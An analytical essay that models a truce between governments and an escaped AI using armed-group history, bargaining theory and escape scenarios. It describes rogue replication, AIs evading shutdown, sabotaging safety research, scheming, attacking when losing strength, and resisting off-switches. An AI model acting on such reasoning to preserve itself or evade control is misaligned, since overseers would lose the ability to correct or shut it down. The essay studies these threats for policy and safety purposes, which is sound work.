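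A later version of an AI could know what its predecessor had promised and still have no reason to honour it. People who train a model to be better at making money might unintentionally weaken its tendency to keep agreements. An uncontrolled AI that built its own successor would face a similar difficulty, since it might not know how to pass on its goals. A developer could also release an unrelated model that a truce with today's AI would not cover.

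A government might not know which AI had made the promise. During the break-in, one agent accidentally posted in another's name, and some agents began adding cryptographic signatures to their messages. A signature shows that the sender holds a particular secret key. If an AI copies itself along with the key, every copy can sign, and the government could not tell whether a message came from the copy it had negotiated with or from a later one that had changed its mind.

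One way around this is to attach the obligations to things a successor needs. If courts could seize an AI's property, as Salib and Goldstein propose, they could also hold whoever took over its money and computers responsible for its promises, much as a company that buys another may have to take on that company's debts. The successor would then have a reason to keep the deal even if it did not care about its predecessor's promises. It would lose that reason once it could get enough money and computers elsewhere, or stop anyone from taking them away.

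## Whether an AI left running would gain or lose strength

Some armed groups have used a lull in the fighting to become strong enough to attack the capital. The Wa army has doubled in size since 1989 without endangering Myanmar's government, and critics of the comparison with AI wrongly treat it as typical. They argue that armed groups stay at roughly the same strength while an AI would keep growing. Whether an AI would grow strong enough to be a threat depends on how fast it grew compared with the people and other AIs opposing it.

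### Two groups that outgrew their limits

Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) ruled Idlib, a province in northwest Syria, before it led the overthrow of the Syrian government in December 2024. The research project Mapping Militants traces it to al-Nusra, a group that al-Qaeda in Iraq set up in 2011 and financed. Al-Nusra soon had its own income from oil fields and from ransoms, usually of $4 million to $25 million. Islamic State began seizing the oil fields in 2014. Al-Nusra later cut its public ties with al-Qaeda and merged with other factions to form HTS, which gained a better source of income in July 2017 when it captured the Bab al-Hawa crossing on the Turkish border. Customs duties there earned it $10 million to $15 million a month, according to This is Beirut's *HTS*.

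By 2020, HTS had also beaten its main rivals. In nine days in January 2019, it took about 80% of the land in Idlib that other rebels held. A ceasefire in March 2020 then halted the government's offensive. Syria's government never accepted HTS's rule, but it made no serious attempt to retake the province for more than four years, which was containment in Staniland's terms.

According to War on the Rocks, HTS's leader used this time to strengthen the group's civilian institutions and reform its forces. A commander quoted by The Jerusalem Post said that the government's 2019 offensive had exposed the rebels' lack of a unified command. HTS developed a new military doctrine, offered to merge with other factions and defeated those that refused. In December 2021 it opened a military academy to train professional officers, according to Just Security. It also built its own drones, armoured vehicles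 and artillery.

Even then, HTS was not especially large. It could mobilise about 30,000 fighters, 15,000 of them full-time (This is Beirut). *Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) and allied groups*, from the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), also cites an estimate of only 10,000, and puts HTS and its allies together at about 43,000. The Wa army is of similar size and has never come close to taking Myanmar's capital.

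HTS had become stronger, but much of the difference came from the Syrian government becoming weaker. Al Majalla's *Why Syrian forces were caught so off-guard by HTS offensive* explains that the government had replaced experienced militias, including Hezbollah, with poorly trained troops. Hezbollah had pulled its fighters back for its war with Israel. Supply lines to the front were weak, and Russia gave much less air support than before.

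HTS took Damascus in December 2024, though an observer that May might reasonably have concluded that the group was in decline. *Crossroads in Idlib* (Ajjoub, 2024), published that month, described three months of widespread protests in Idlib against HTS, with demonstrators calling for its leader's removal.

Sudan's Rapid Support Forces (RSF) grew with the state's help. President Omar al-Bashir's government created the force in 2013 from militias it had used in Darfur, and Bashir came to rely on it as a counterweight to the army. It started with roughly 6,000 fighters and had around 100,000 by 2023, though estimates vary widely. Its commander, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, took over major gold mines in Darfur in 2017 and earned more money by sending fighters to Yemen for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. In 2019 he joined the generals who removed Bashir. The army later pressed him to merge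 the RSF into the army within two years, but he wanted ten, and in April 2023 the two forces went to war. United Nations experts say there are credible reports that the Emirates armed the RSF during the war, which the Emirates deny.

The RSF was the government's ally for most of that decade, so its history shows how fast a group can grow when a state pays for it. That is probably faster than a group grows when a state leaves it alone.

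Most armed groups run into limits much earlier. Islamic State's branch in West Africa had failed to spread beyond the region around Lake Chad, according to the UN monitors' report attached to *Letter dated 6 February 2025 from the President of the Security Council* (2025). The monitors blamed military pressure, lack of money and continual fighting with Boko Haram. They also warned that JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate in the Sahel, could become less cohesive because it had begun to recruit beyond its traditional Fulani and Tuareg base. Holding territory also takes fighters, and Crisis Group judged that HTS was stretched thin after taking most of Syria.

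The Wa army grew by an average of about 2% a year, and the RSF by about a third a year. Armed groups can grow a great deal, but they usually take many years. An AI might grow much faster, because software can be copied in minutes, while a fighter takes years to raise and train.

### Four ways an AI could grow

An AI could get more hardware, run better software on the hardware it had, switch to newer models that others had built, or take control of the production of chips, machines and electricity.

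In November 2024, METR studied whether an AI could grow by acquiring hardware, which it called "rogue replication". It found no decisive barrier to a sufficiently capable AI getting money, spending it on computing power and evading shutdown, although the models of the time could not do all of this. Some researchers who take the possibility seriously think governments might struggle to remove every copy of a roughly human-level AI, but could still keep it away from most of the world's chips. Its position might also get worse over time, as manufacturers and sellers became more careful about who received newer and better chips.

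Money would limit such an AI too. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and that its spending is quadrupling each year. If an escaped AI earned as much as HTS did at the Turkish border, at most $180 million a year, its income would be less than half a percent of Anthropic's annual rate of spending. If the AI's income then doubled every year while Anthropic's spending kept quadrupling, that share would fall below a tenth of a percent after three years.

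Better software could let an AI do more without buying anything, and AI software is improving very quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks, covering mathematics, science and games such as chess, fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science at a cost of about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

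An AI with fixed hardware probably could not capture all of that improvement, which would let it do 13 times as much work of the same quality after one year and 169 times as much after two. The estimate compares different models, and the cheap model of mid-2026 did not exist in January 2025. An AI that kept running the same model on the same machines could make its code more efficient, but to gain much more it would have to train a version of itself that needs less computing power. That would require experiments, for which the leading laboratories have far more hardware.

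Part of the fall may also reflect profit margins. The cost of a given score falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competition removes it. An AI running its own copy would never have paid the premium, so it would gain nothing when the premium disappeared. The rate also varies between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.23-fold on a harder one.

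An escaped AI could avoid doing its own research by using models that other people had released. In late 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models able to run on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models. An AI that adopted each new open model could stay about that far behind for as long as developers kept releasing them. But a new model might not share the old one's goals, so the escaped AI would have to retrain it, supervise it or risk losing control of its computers to it. An AI that stole the laboratories' unreleased models could close the gap entirely but would face the same problem.

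Physical production would matter most in the long run, because an AI that could make its own chips and electricity would no longer need to buy them from people. HTS gained a little of this independence by making weapons in its own workshops. An AI would need factories, mines, power stations and enough robots to run them. No AI controls anything like this today, and it would be hard to build and even harder to hide.

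### Why falling costs also help defenders

Governments and companies benefit from cheaper AI too. If checking a suspicious record took as much work as answering one of those science questions, checking a million records would have cost about $300,000 in early 2025 and about $400 by mid-2026. Defenders could also afford to look for flaws in software they had previously left unexamined.

*The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, by the economist Tabarrok (2026), argues that open models threaten the leading AI companies less than they appear to, because the newest models are both better than older ones and cheaper to run at any given level of performance. An escaped AI running on an old model would be at a similar disadvantage, because its opponents could buy work of the same quality for less.

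The cost of running the best models, by contrast, has been rising between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, according to *The Price of Progress*, as developers build larger models that do more reasoning. A fixed budget therefore buys more and more work at the level of older models, but it may not be enough to run the best current ones. This favours whichever side has more money, and an escaped AI is unlikely to outspend the laboratories.

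Cheaper AI helps some defenders more than others. A large bank could add AI monitoring within weeks, while a small hospital might take years to replace its old software, and an attacker can seek out the hospital. So the overall balance could move in the defenders' favour while some of them became easier to attack.

### Falling behind the laboratories

The argument for expecting an escaped AI to weaken is that strength is relative. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. At that rate, an AI whose hardware stayed the same would have about a hundredth of its original share of that capacity after three years, even if its software improved as fast as everyone else's.

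One side could end up with far more agents than the other. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computers now being built could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026), a former OpenAI forecaster, said the group that attacked Hugging Face had about a thousand agents and warned that companies that automated AI research would have groups hundreds of times larger. An escaped AI would face overwhelming opposition if those larger groups were loyal to people. If they were not, the AI still inside the laboratory would be more dangerous than the escaped one, because its hardware would grow along with the company's.

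An AI that was falling behind the laboratories' models could still become more harmful, because some kinds of harm require only a fixed level of skill. A bank's security may depend on how its defences compare with the attacker's tools, but an AI that knew enough to help make a biological weapon would be dangerous even if the laboratories' models were far ahead. In the bargaining model, relative strength mainly determines an AI's chance of winning a war, whereas its absolute abilities help determine how much the war would destroy.

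A larger operation would also be easier to find, because it has more machines, payments and activity for investigators to notice. Suppose each site an AI uses has a 2% chance of discovery in a given month. If finding one site reveals nothing about the others, the AI loses 2% of its sites a month on average and can grow as long as it adds more than that. If finding one reveals them all, the AI's chance of getting through the month undiscovered falls from 98% with one site to 36% with fifty. Keeping the sites separate would limit this risk but make them harder to direct, a trade-off that rebel organisations also face with their units.

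METR's 2026 Frontier Risk Report provides the best evidence on how well AIs could handle this. It drew on access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company had made shutting it down a high priority.

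These agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at stealth, strategic judgment and predicting what an opponent would do, all of which an AI in hiding would need. METR also knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken extreme actions to gain long-term power. When they broke rules, it was usually to finish a difficult task or appear to have finished it.

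In early 2026, METR warned that more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible within months, and models have improved a good deal since that assessment. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The agents worked together well, but they ran on computers that OpenAI controlled, so the incident is little evidence that they could have survived a determined shutdown.

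### What escape scenarios assume

Several writers have imagined what might happen after an AI escapes. These stories cannot establish which outcome is likely. They are useful mainly because they end so differently, and readers can see which assumptions lead to the different endings.

In one scenario, an AI called U3 escapes unnoticed and continues to work inside the company that built it. It improves mostly there, on the company's hardware. It provokes a conflict between the United States and China, releases engineered diseases and defeats the surviving humans within about a year. In another, an AI called Clippy takes over a billion devices and trains itself to become much more powerful. Governments try to lock down the internet, which causes a recession but leaves most of Clippy's networks running, and humanity is gone within a month.

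Two other scenarios are less extreme. In one, an AI called ALICE escapes from Google DeepMind, which announces the escape and devotes itself to stopping ALICE. Within days, ALICE contacts the American president with demands. The scenario does not follow ALICE's growth after that. In the mildest scenario, several weak AIs escape and spread like malware, but they never become the main threat. Governments respond by taking control of computing and telecommunications, and shortages of data and computing power delay superintelligence for years.

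In the scenarios where an AI wins, it avoids the usual limits on computing power and physical action. U3 never loses access to its developer's data centre, and Clippy obtains enormous computing power before anyone can stop it. Both stories also include advanced robotics, which lets the AI act in the physical world without people's cooperation. An AI cut off from large data centres and dependent on human suppliers would be more like the AIs in the mildest scenario.

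A scenario exercise in Washington suggests how defenders might lose their advantage through delay. The players included prominent AI researchers and current or former government officials. After an AI conspicuously went rogue, they agreed to switch off AI systems internationally, but this took months. By then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The players largely agreed that they had lost, because the AI would probably find some way to expand.

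Part of the players' difficulty was that they had also switched off every AI that might have competed with the escaped one. An escaped AI on a few computers would normally fall behind quickly, but it could catch up if everyone else stopped. The players were judging how the story would continue, so their verdict does not establish that the AI would have won. It also does not mean that a pause would always be a mistake, because a pause that kept powerful defensive AIs running, or that stopped the escaped AI from getting hardware, would have different effects from the one in the exercise.

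### Gaining, keeping level or falling behind

An escaped AI could gain on its opponents, keep pace with them or fall behind. The table shows how an AI would fare if it started with 0.01% of the world's capacity for running agents and that capacity kept growing 4.6-fold a year.

| Path | AI's growth each year | Its share after three years | Evidence that would suggest this path |
|---|---|---|---|
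| Gaining | 10-fold | 0.1% | It replaces lost machines faster than officials find them, or can do things that no available open model can |
| Keeping level | 4.6-fold | 0.01% | Its abilities improve soon after each release of a strong open model, and its activity grows about as fast as AI use generally |
| Falling behind | None | 0.0001% | Updated defences stop its old methods, and it is slow to replace the machines it loses |

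Even the AI that grew tenfold every year would take about six years to reach 1% of the world's capacity. It could become dangerous much sooner if it used its hardware far better than others did, or if a small share were enough to do great harm. Control of chip production would be a stronger warning sign than a temporary rise in the AI's share, because such control would remove one of the main limits on its growth.

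On the evidence so far, an AI that had lost access to large data centres would most likely fall behind in hardware but stay within a year or so of the leading models in ability, if it could use open models. An AI that could improve itself faster than the laboratories improved their models would be an exception. Progress towards such an AI is hard to track, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

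Officials might think an escaped AI was falling behind when it was deliberately keeping quiet, much as HTS looked weak during the protests of 2024. They would also have to monitor their own defences, because governments could weaken if laboratories shut down the models that were helping to contain the AI, just as Syria's government weakened when Hezbollah's fighters left.

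## Shifting power and promises that do not bind

A government may attack an AI because it expects the AI to grow stronger, and an AI may attack because it expects to grow weaker. Either attack can happen even when both sides would do better under a truce.

### Why a rising power's promise fails

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) describes a dispute between two states, A and B, that lasts for many periods. A becomes stronger after the first period, and from then on it can demand everything except the minimum that keeps B from fighting. B foresees this, and the most A can offer in compensation is everything in dispute during the first period. If B would still gain more by fighting while it is strong, it launches a preventive attack.

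Some divisions would be better for both states than this war, but they all require A to take less than it could get later, and nobody can force A to do that. This is the commitment problem. Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that both states would welcome a guarantee from A, but both know it would be worthless once A was dominant.

The two states in Fearon's model agree about their chances of winning, and each knows what the other wants. B still fights, even if it expects no attack, because it fears the peace it would have to accept later.

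German leaders had a similar fear in 1914, when Russia's military power was growing. A stronger Russia might never have invaded, but it could have pursued a more aggressive policy in the Balkans, which might have destabilised Germany's ally Austria-Hungary. Russia could have promised restraint, but Austria-Hungary could not have enforced that promise once Russia was stronger. Fearon does not think this fear caused the First World War by itself, because German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. But the fear probably made them more willing to risk a war.

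Goldstein quotes a 1987 article by the political scientist Jack Levy on when such fears lead to war. A declining state compares the danger of delay with what it would lose by fighting now. Delay is much less dangerous if the rival has limited room to grow, and especially if it is unlikely to overtake the declining state. The Wa army never looked likely to overtake Myanmar's, so by this reasoning the generals had little to fear from waiting.

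### A worked example

In this invented example, a government and an AI dispute a prize worth 1 in each of ten periods. Their relative strength changes once, after the first period. The side that grows weaker has a chance *p* of winning a war that starts before the change and a chance *q* of winning one that starts after it. A war reduces that side's payoff by *c*, and the winner takes the prize for every remaining period.

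If the declining side fights now, it can expect 10*p* − *c*. If it waits, it gets at most 1 in the first period. The stronger side will then offer it only what it could expect from fighting over the other nine periods, which is 9*q* − *c*, or nothing if that figure is negative. The declining side therefore does better to fight now if:

10*p* − *c* > 1 + max(0, 9*q* − *c*)

| Who is deciding | Chance of winning now, *p* | Chance later, *q* | Cost of war, *c* | Value of fighting now | Value of waiting | Choice |
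|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government with steady strength | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2 | 6 | 6.2 | Wait |
| Government losing strength | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2 | 6 | 3.5 | Attack |
| Government facing a ruinous war | 0.8 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Wait |
| AI losing strength | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | Attack |

A government whose strength holds steady gets slightly more by waiting, so it tolerates the AI. If its chance of winning will fall to 0.5, it attacks. The AI could prevent this war by promising the government 0.65 of the prize in every period, if the government believed the promise. The government would then get 6.5 and the AI 3.5, more than either would get by fighting. But over the last nine periods, the AI would get only 3.15 by keeping the promise, whereas it could get 6.5 by offering the government no more than its war value of 2.5.

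When war would be ruinous, the government waits even though it knows what will happen. It gets 1 in the first period and nothing in the other nine, because fighting for them would be worth −3. The truce is stable because the government never comes to prefer war, but it does not keep the government safe.

The AI in the last row would lose a war four times out of five, but it attacks because it would have no chance of winning after the first period. An escaped AI that was falling behind the laboratories in hardware could be in this position. Such an AI would wait if its losses from a war exceeded 1, or if its later chance of winning stayed above about 0.11. A government that is about to disarm an AI completely therefore gives it more reason to attack than one that leaves it some means of defence.

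### Growth, sudden jumps and self-improvement

Goldstein argues that AI could produce larger and faster shifts in power than any earlier rivalry, for three reasons. First, AI models improve predictably as developers use more data and computing power, which developers have a financial reason to keep doing. Second, models sometimes acquire an ability suddenly, after many rounds of growth in which they could not perform the task at all. Third, AIs could help design better AIs, which would be better still at designing their successors.

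Predictable growth is the least dangerous kind of power shift, because both sides can plan for it and adjust their terms. Goldstein cites later work by Levy that links abrupt changes to a higher risk of war, with examples such as Russia's completion of the Trans-Siberian railway in 1904 and Iraq's nuclear programme. Leaders tend to treat the speed of a rival's rise as a sign of how far it will go. A fast rise also leaves them less time to rearm, find allies or negotiate.

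A jump in one ability would not always change the odds of a war by much. An AI that suddenly became excellent at finding software flaws might still have too few computers to exploit them widely. Goldstein also treats AI progress as strengthening humanity's opponent, but new models in the laboratories could strengthen people against an escaped AI. The worked example shows that a shift in power in either direction can start a war.

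Some preventive attacks are much smaller than the war in the example. Israel bombed a single Iraqi reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. A government might destroy a chip factory that an AI was about to take over, and then go back to tolerating the AI. It could do so only if the AI treated the strike as limited.

### Off-switches and other strategic territory

An agreement can change who is stronger. Before the Winter War of 1939, Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary to defend Leningrad. The Finns could have spared the islands, but they did not trust Stalin to stop there, and giving them up would have made his next demand harder to resist. Fearon thinks this distrust may have contributed to a war that both sides clearly wanted to avoid.

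Goldstein sees the same difficulty in bargaining over an off-switch. An AI that lets people turn it off becomes weaker. If it had a 0.2 chance of winning a war before it accepted a fully reliable switch, it would have no chance afterwards, like the AI in the last row of the table. It could then rely only on the government's promise that nobody would use the switch without good reason, as it would under the *Model Amnesty Project*'s terms.

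A right to self-improvement raises the opposite problem, since people would be agreeing to let the AI become stronger. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise, because even a limited right to improve would shift some power to the AI.

Limited shifts in power may be manageable, however. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) describes a 1996 model by Fearon in which two states bargain over land that also gives them military strength. If each small piece of land only slightly changes their odds of winning a war, they never fight. One state gains land step by step, and at each step it leaves the other just enough to make fighting pointless. War becomes possible when a small piece of land, such as a mountain pass, changes those odds substantially.

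This suggests handing over an off-switch in stages. An AI could give people control of a tenth of its computers at a time, and people could release some money or legal protection in return at each stage. The plan would fail if one part of the switch carried most of the power. If an AI can restart itself from a single machine, a switch that covers 90% of its computers gives people little power over it, because most of the power comes with the last few machines.

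### How much a side can lose before it attacks

The worked example makes war look very likely. With a war cost of 2, the government attacks if its chance of winning will fall from 0.8 to below about 0.78. This result depends heavily on the assumption that the stronger side takes everything both sides save by avoiding a later war.

Suppose the AI would also lose 2 from a war, so that peace after the first period saves 4 in total. If the two sides split this equally, the government gets 2 more than its war value, and waiting is worth 1 + 9*q*. The government then tolerates any fall that leaves its chance above about 0.56. If it could keep the whole saving, it would tolerate a fall to just over a third.

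Powell analyses a dispute in which the declining side makes the offers and so keeps what is saved by avoiding war. War destroys a fraction *d* of the prize, and both sides care about the distant future almost as much as the present. The declining side attacks if its chance of winning will fall by more than *d*/(1 − *d*). That threshold is 25 percentage points if war would destroy a fifth of the prize, and just over 5 points if it would destroy a twentieth. Toleration is therefore easier to sustain when war would be more destructive. It is also easier when the declining side bargains well, but a government can hardly count on out-bargaining an AI that is becoming more capable.

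A slower shift in power also helps keep the peace. In the example, a sudden fall in the government's chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.5 leads to war. If the same fall happens in six steps, starting with about 2 percentage points and ending with 10, the AI can keep the peace even if it takes all the savings. It does so by leaving the government the whole prize for six periods. The government gets 6 in total, exactly what it would expect from attacking at the start. It gets nothing for the last four periods because it could no longer gain anything from a war. The early steps have to be small because each loss of strength affects every period still to come.

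Gradual change therefore prevents the war without protecting the government's position.

### Uncertainty and the fear of a first strike

Officials would not know in advance how far their chances would fall. Suppose they think the figure in the example might stay at 0.8 or drop suddenly to 0.5. If the AI would take all the savings from peace, a 7.5% probability of the drop is enough to make an immediate attack worthwhile. If the two sides would split the savings equally, the probability has to exceed 80%. So a small risk of a sudden drop could justify attacking an AI that people expected to drive a hard bargain.

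Talking may not settle how strong each side is. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. According to Fearon, the Japanese had much better intelligence but could not use it to win concessions, because explaining how they planned to fight would have made the plan less likely to work. An AI that knew of a flaw in a power grid's software would have the same difficulty, because people could repair the flaw if the AI described it to prove its strength.

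The advantage of striking first makes matters worse. Powell treats it as another kind of power shift, because a side that decides not to attack gives its opponent the chance to strike first. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, no division of it can deter both sides when a side's chance of winning is more than 25 percentage points higher if it strikes first than if it strikes second. The advantage could be larger than that for a government that had found an AI in one data centre and feared that it would copy itself elsewhere overnight. It would be much smaller against an AI that had already spread.

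Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first often causes a war by itself. In July 1914, leaders seem to have believed strongly in this advantage, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. The advantage mainly leaves fewer acceptable bargains, which makes other disagreements more dangerous.

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, studies how fear might lead people and an AI to attack each other. In the model, the AI earns a reward of 1 each period until people shut it down, and it can end that risk permanently by seizing control. If the AI values a reward in the next period at 99% of a reward now and faces a 1% chance of shutdown each period, it would accept a loss of up to about 49 periods' reward to seize control. If it values the next period's reward at 90% and faces a 10% chance of shutdown, it would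 accept a loss of only up to about 3.7 periods' reward.

Saklakov then lets people choose between trusting the AI and shutting it down before it can act. If the AI would lose nothing by seizing control, people who know this will not trust it, and there is no stable peace. Mutual trust can last if seizing control would leave the AI worse off, but each side may still attack if it expects the other to, as in Salib and Goldstein's game with gains from trade.

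In the model, an attempt to seize control always succeeds. If a failed attempt meant immediate shutdown, the more patient AI would need about a 51% chance of success to make trying worthwhile, even if the attempt had no other downside. An AI with the 20% chance used in the worked example would not try.

People in this model also cannot offer the AI anything, and their chance of shutting it down is fixed, though in practice they could change that chance. If they credibly reduced it from 1% to 0.1% per period, the largest loss that the patient AI would accept to seize control would fall from about 49 to 8. But if officials became more suspicious, they would be more likely to shut the AI down, which could give it more reason to act first.

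Even a steady balance of power may not keep the peace if it is expensive to maintain. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. In Powell's model, at least one side prefers war if fighting would destroy less than the two sides spend on guarding against each other. A government that had to rebuild its computer networks every year to keep an AI out might also prefer to fight, although the United States never launched the war that Eisenhower considered.

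### Capping an AI's strength

Limiting the AI's strength could prevent a war where a promise to share would not. Goldstein proposes slowing the growth of AI capabilities and restricting the use of AIs to improve other AIs. In the worked example, a cap that kept the government's chance of winning above 0.78 would remove its reason to attack. The AI could benefit too, because it could expect almost 4 under the cap but less than 2 from a war at the start. It would not have to keep a promise against its own interests, since it would never become strong enough to profit from breaking one.

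Fearon notes that a rising state can have good reason to limit its own strength so that its rivals have less cause to attack. In classical European diplomacy, for example, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make gains as well.

A cap on the AI alone could create the opposite danger. If the laboratories kept improving their models while an escaped AI stayed the same, the AI would become relatively weaker and might strike early. The diplomats' solution would be to slow the laboratories or allow the AI more computing power. Few officials would agree to strengthen an AI they already feared, and doing so would be a serious mistake if the AI was only pretending to be weak.

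A cap is hard to set because an AI's abilities can jump suddenly. Officials might permit a modest improvement in its software and find that it had gained an important new ability. They would need to leave a wide margin, and the cap would be useful only if they could check that the AI was keeping to it.

### Promises that an AI could not break

Mohseni examines how much people and an AI could gain from a binding promise. After a first period, people choose whether to halt the development of more capable and more independent AI. If they halt it, both sides keep what they have. Otherwise, the two sides bargain again, with the AI in a stronger position.

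Suppose the present arrangement gives people 5 and the AI 5. Further development would raise the total to 20, but the stronger AI would leave people only 3, so people halt it. Both sides would be better off if development continued and people received 6 and the AI 14. If the AI could bind itself to that division in advance, people would let development continue. If development would instead reduce the total to 9, no division could leave both sides at least as well off as before, and people would be right to halt it whatever the AI promised.

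Mohseni proves that with a binding promise, the only halts that remain are of the latter kind, which economists call efficient. An efficient outcome can still be ungenerous to people. In the example, the AI could persuade them to continue by promising them barely more than 5, and keep almost all of the gain.

An AI that cared enough about people would not need to bind itself, because it would give them an acceptable share anyway. In Mohseni's numerical example, it would have to be close to perfectly aligned to care that much. A moderate amount of care can make matters worse, because the AI gives people a better deal today and they then have more to lose by letting it become stronger.

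The result applies only while people can still halt development. They would have much less to offer an AI that had escaped and was growing without their help. Mohseni therefore recommends creating ways to bind AIs early, because a later agreement would reflect the AI's greater power. Any such arrangement would have to keep binding an AI that might eventually outthink the people enforcing it.

### Deals with AIs that expect to be replaced

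An AI that will soon be obsolete has much more to gain from a deal. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers AIs that secretly work against their developers but have less than a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future. In its opening story, set in 2028, a misaligned AI that is too weak to take over sabotages safety research whenever it can do so unnoticed. Its developer never finds out and releases a more capable successor that does take over.

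The early AI gains nothing from this unless its successor shares its goals or chooses to reward it, and neither is likely. The successor may want something quite different, and the early AI cannot negotiate with it, as it can with people, because the successor does not exist yet. The early AI could try to train its successor to share its goals, but it would have to do so in secret, and its own developer already failed at a similar task under easier conditions.

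Redwood Research proposes that developers pay such an AI through a foundation with trustees who represent its interests. In return, the AI would stop its sabotage, demonstrate how it is misaligned and report any security flaws it knew about. Most of the money would stay invested until investigators had better tools for reading an AI's motives. They could then examine the stored records and decide whether it had kept the deal. Because payment would depend on people staying in control, the AI would have a reason to help them do so.

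A modest offer might be enough for a misaligned AI to accept a deal. If the AI values control of the future at 100 and has a 1% chance of getting it, refusing is worth 1. An offer it values at 5 is worth 2 if it thinks there is a 40% chance that people will keep their promise, which is more than refusing is worth.

The commitment problem now lies mainly with people, who could take the AI's help and then retire it without paying. The AI would have some reasons to trust them. Developers could set the money aside in advance, hand it to trustees with a legal duty to the AI, and build a record of paying for small favours that can be checked quickly. As with the proposed amnesty, they would also have a reputation with later AIs to protect.

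The AI would also have good reasons to doubt an offer. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* points out that researchers often place AIs in simulated situations without telling them, so a genuine offer may look like another test. An AI that admits to scheming also risks being retrained. It may not remember the negotiation, while the developer keeps everything the AI revealed. One proposal is for companies to mark genuine offers with a tag they never use in deception, and to compensate AIs they have deceived in safety tests. But the more situations the tag covered, the fewer tests developers could run that rely on deceiving the AI.

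Researchers have already tried paying a model. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic gave Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks instead of misleading the experimenters. When they offered a deal, the model took it more than 75% of the time. They donated the promised $4,000 to causes it chose. But the money had no more effect than an offer to pass the model's objections to Fish. The experiment suggests that an honest way to object can change an AI's behaviour, but it is little evidence that payment would win over an AI with ambitions of its own.

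Payment could also encourage the behaviour it is meant to expose. Transformer gives the example of offering $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming. An AI might respond by scheming, keeping the evidence and selling it.

These proposals mostly concern AIs that are still inside a company. The developer can train such an AI on documents about the deal so that it knows the terms, which nobody could do with an escaped AI. Even so, a payment might persuade an escaped AI that was losing strength to keep the peace. The AI in the worked example expects 1.5 from attacking and 1 from waiting. A later payment that it valued at 1 would change its choice if it thought people were more than 50% likely to pay, and a payment of 2 would do so if it thought they were more than 25% likely to. A foundation could make the offer more believable by holding the money, but a government able to seize it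 would still have to choose not to.

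## Checking that an AI keeps to its limits

A cap on an AI's strength could remove a government's reason to attack the AI, but only if officials could tell whether it was staying under the cap. They would need to know what the AI was doing, what it was capable of doing, and what it intended to do later.

Governments use different methods to check an armed group's present conduct, capability and intentions. Ceasefire monitors investigate reported violations, and counts of troops and weapons measure capability. Intelligence services rely on informants and intercepted messages to learn what a group intends. They make their worst mistakes in judging intentions, because a group can obey a ceasefire while preparing to break it.

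### Whether monitors prolong peace

The political scientist Page Fortna studied 115 periods of peace in or after civil wars in *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?* (2004). In 47 of them, the same parties later went back to war. International personnel went to keep the peace in 41 cases. According to a summary by GSDRC, a research service on development, their presence reduced the risk of another war by more than 55%, and observer missions reduced it by about 81%. If a truce had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 40% chance of collapsing within ten years. An 81% reduction in the yearly risk would cut that to about 9%.

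Fortna found that missions with the parties' consent tended to go to harder cases, which suggests that these figures don't just reflect peacekeepers going where peace was likely to last anyway. Peacekeepers went to over 78% of wars that ended in an informal truce but only 11% of those that ended in victory, after which peace is generally more stable. The data also probably leave out some short-lived ceasefires that nobody monitored, which would make peacekeeping look less useful than it was. But only 55 of the cases date from after the Cold War, when most of the missions took place, so the estimates are uncertain. Hultman, Kathman and Shannon (2016) argue that the number and type of personnel also matter.

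Observers are too few to stop an army, so their success suggests that information and outside attention help keep the peace. The figures don't show how much each one helps, because a mission usually brings diplomatic pressure as well as information.

Two features of these missions would be hard to reproduce with an AI. Peacekeepers mostly went to countries with small armies, while stronger governments, including those of India, Nigeria and the Philippines, resisted having them. The governments most able to contain an AI might also be unwilling to let outsiders monitor them. Peacekeepers can also come from countries with little stake in a war, but in a truce between people and an AI, every human inspector would belong to one side, and an AI inspector might sympathise with the other.

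### How Israel misread Hamas

Before the attack of 7 October 2023, Israel had evidence of Hamas's conduct, capability and plans. Hamas had stayed out of Israel's short wars with Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group in Gaza, in August 2022 and May 2023. This fitted a belief that Hamas cared more about governing Gaza than about fighting.

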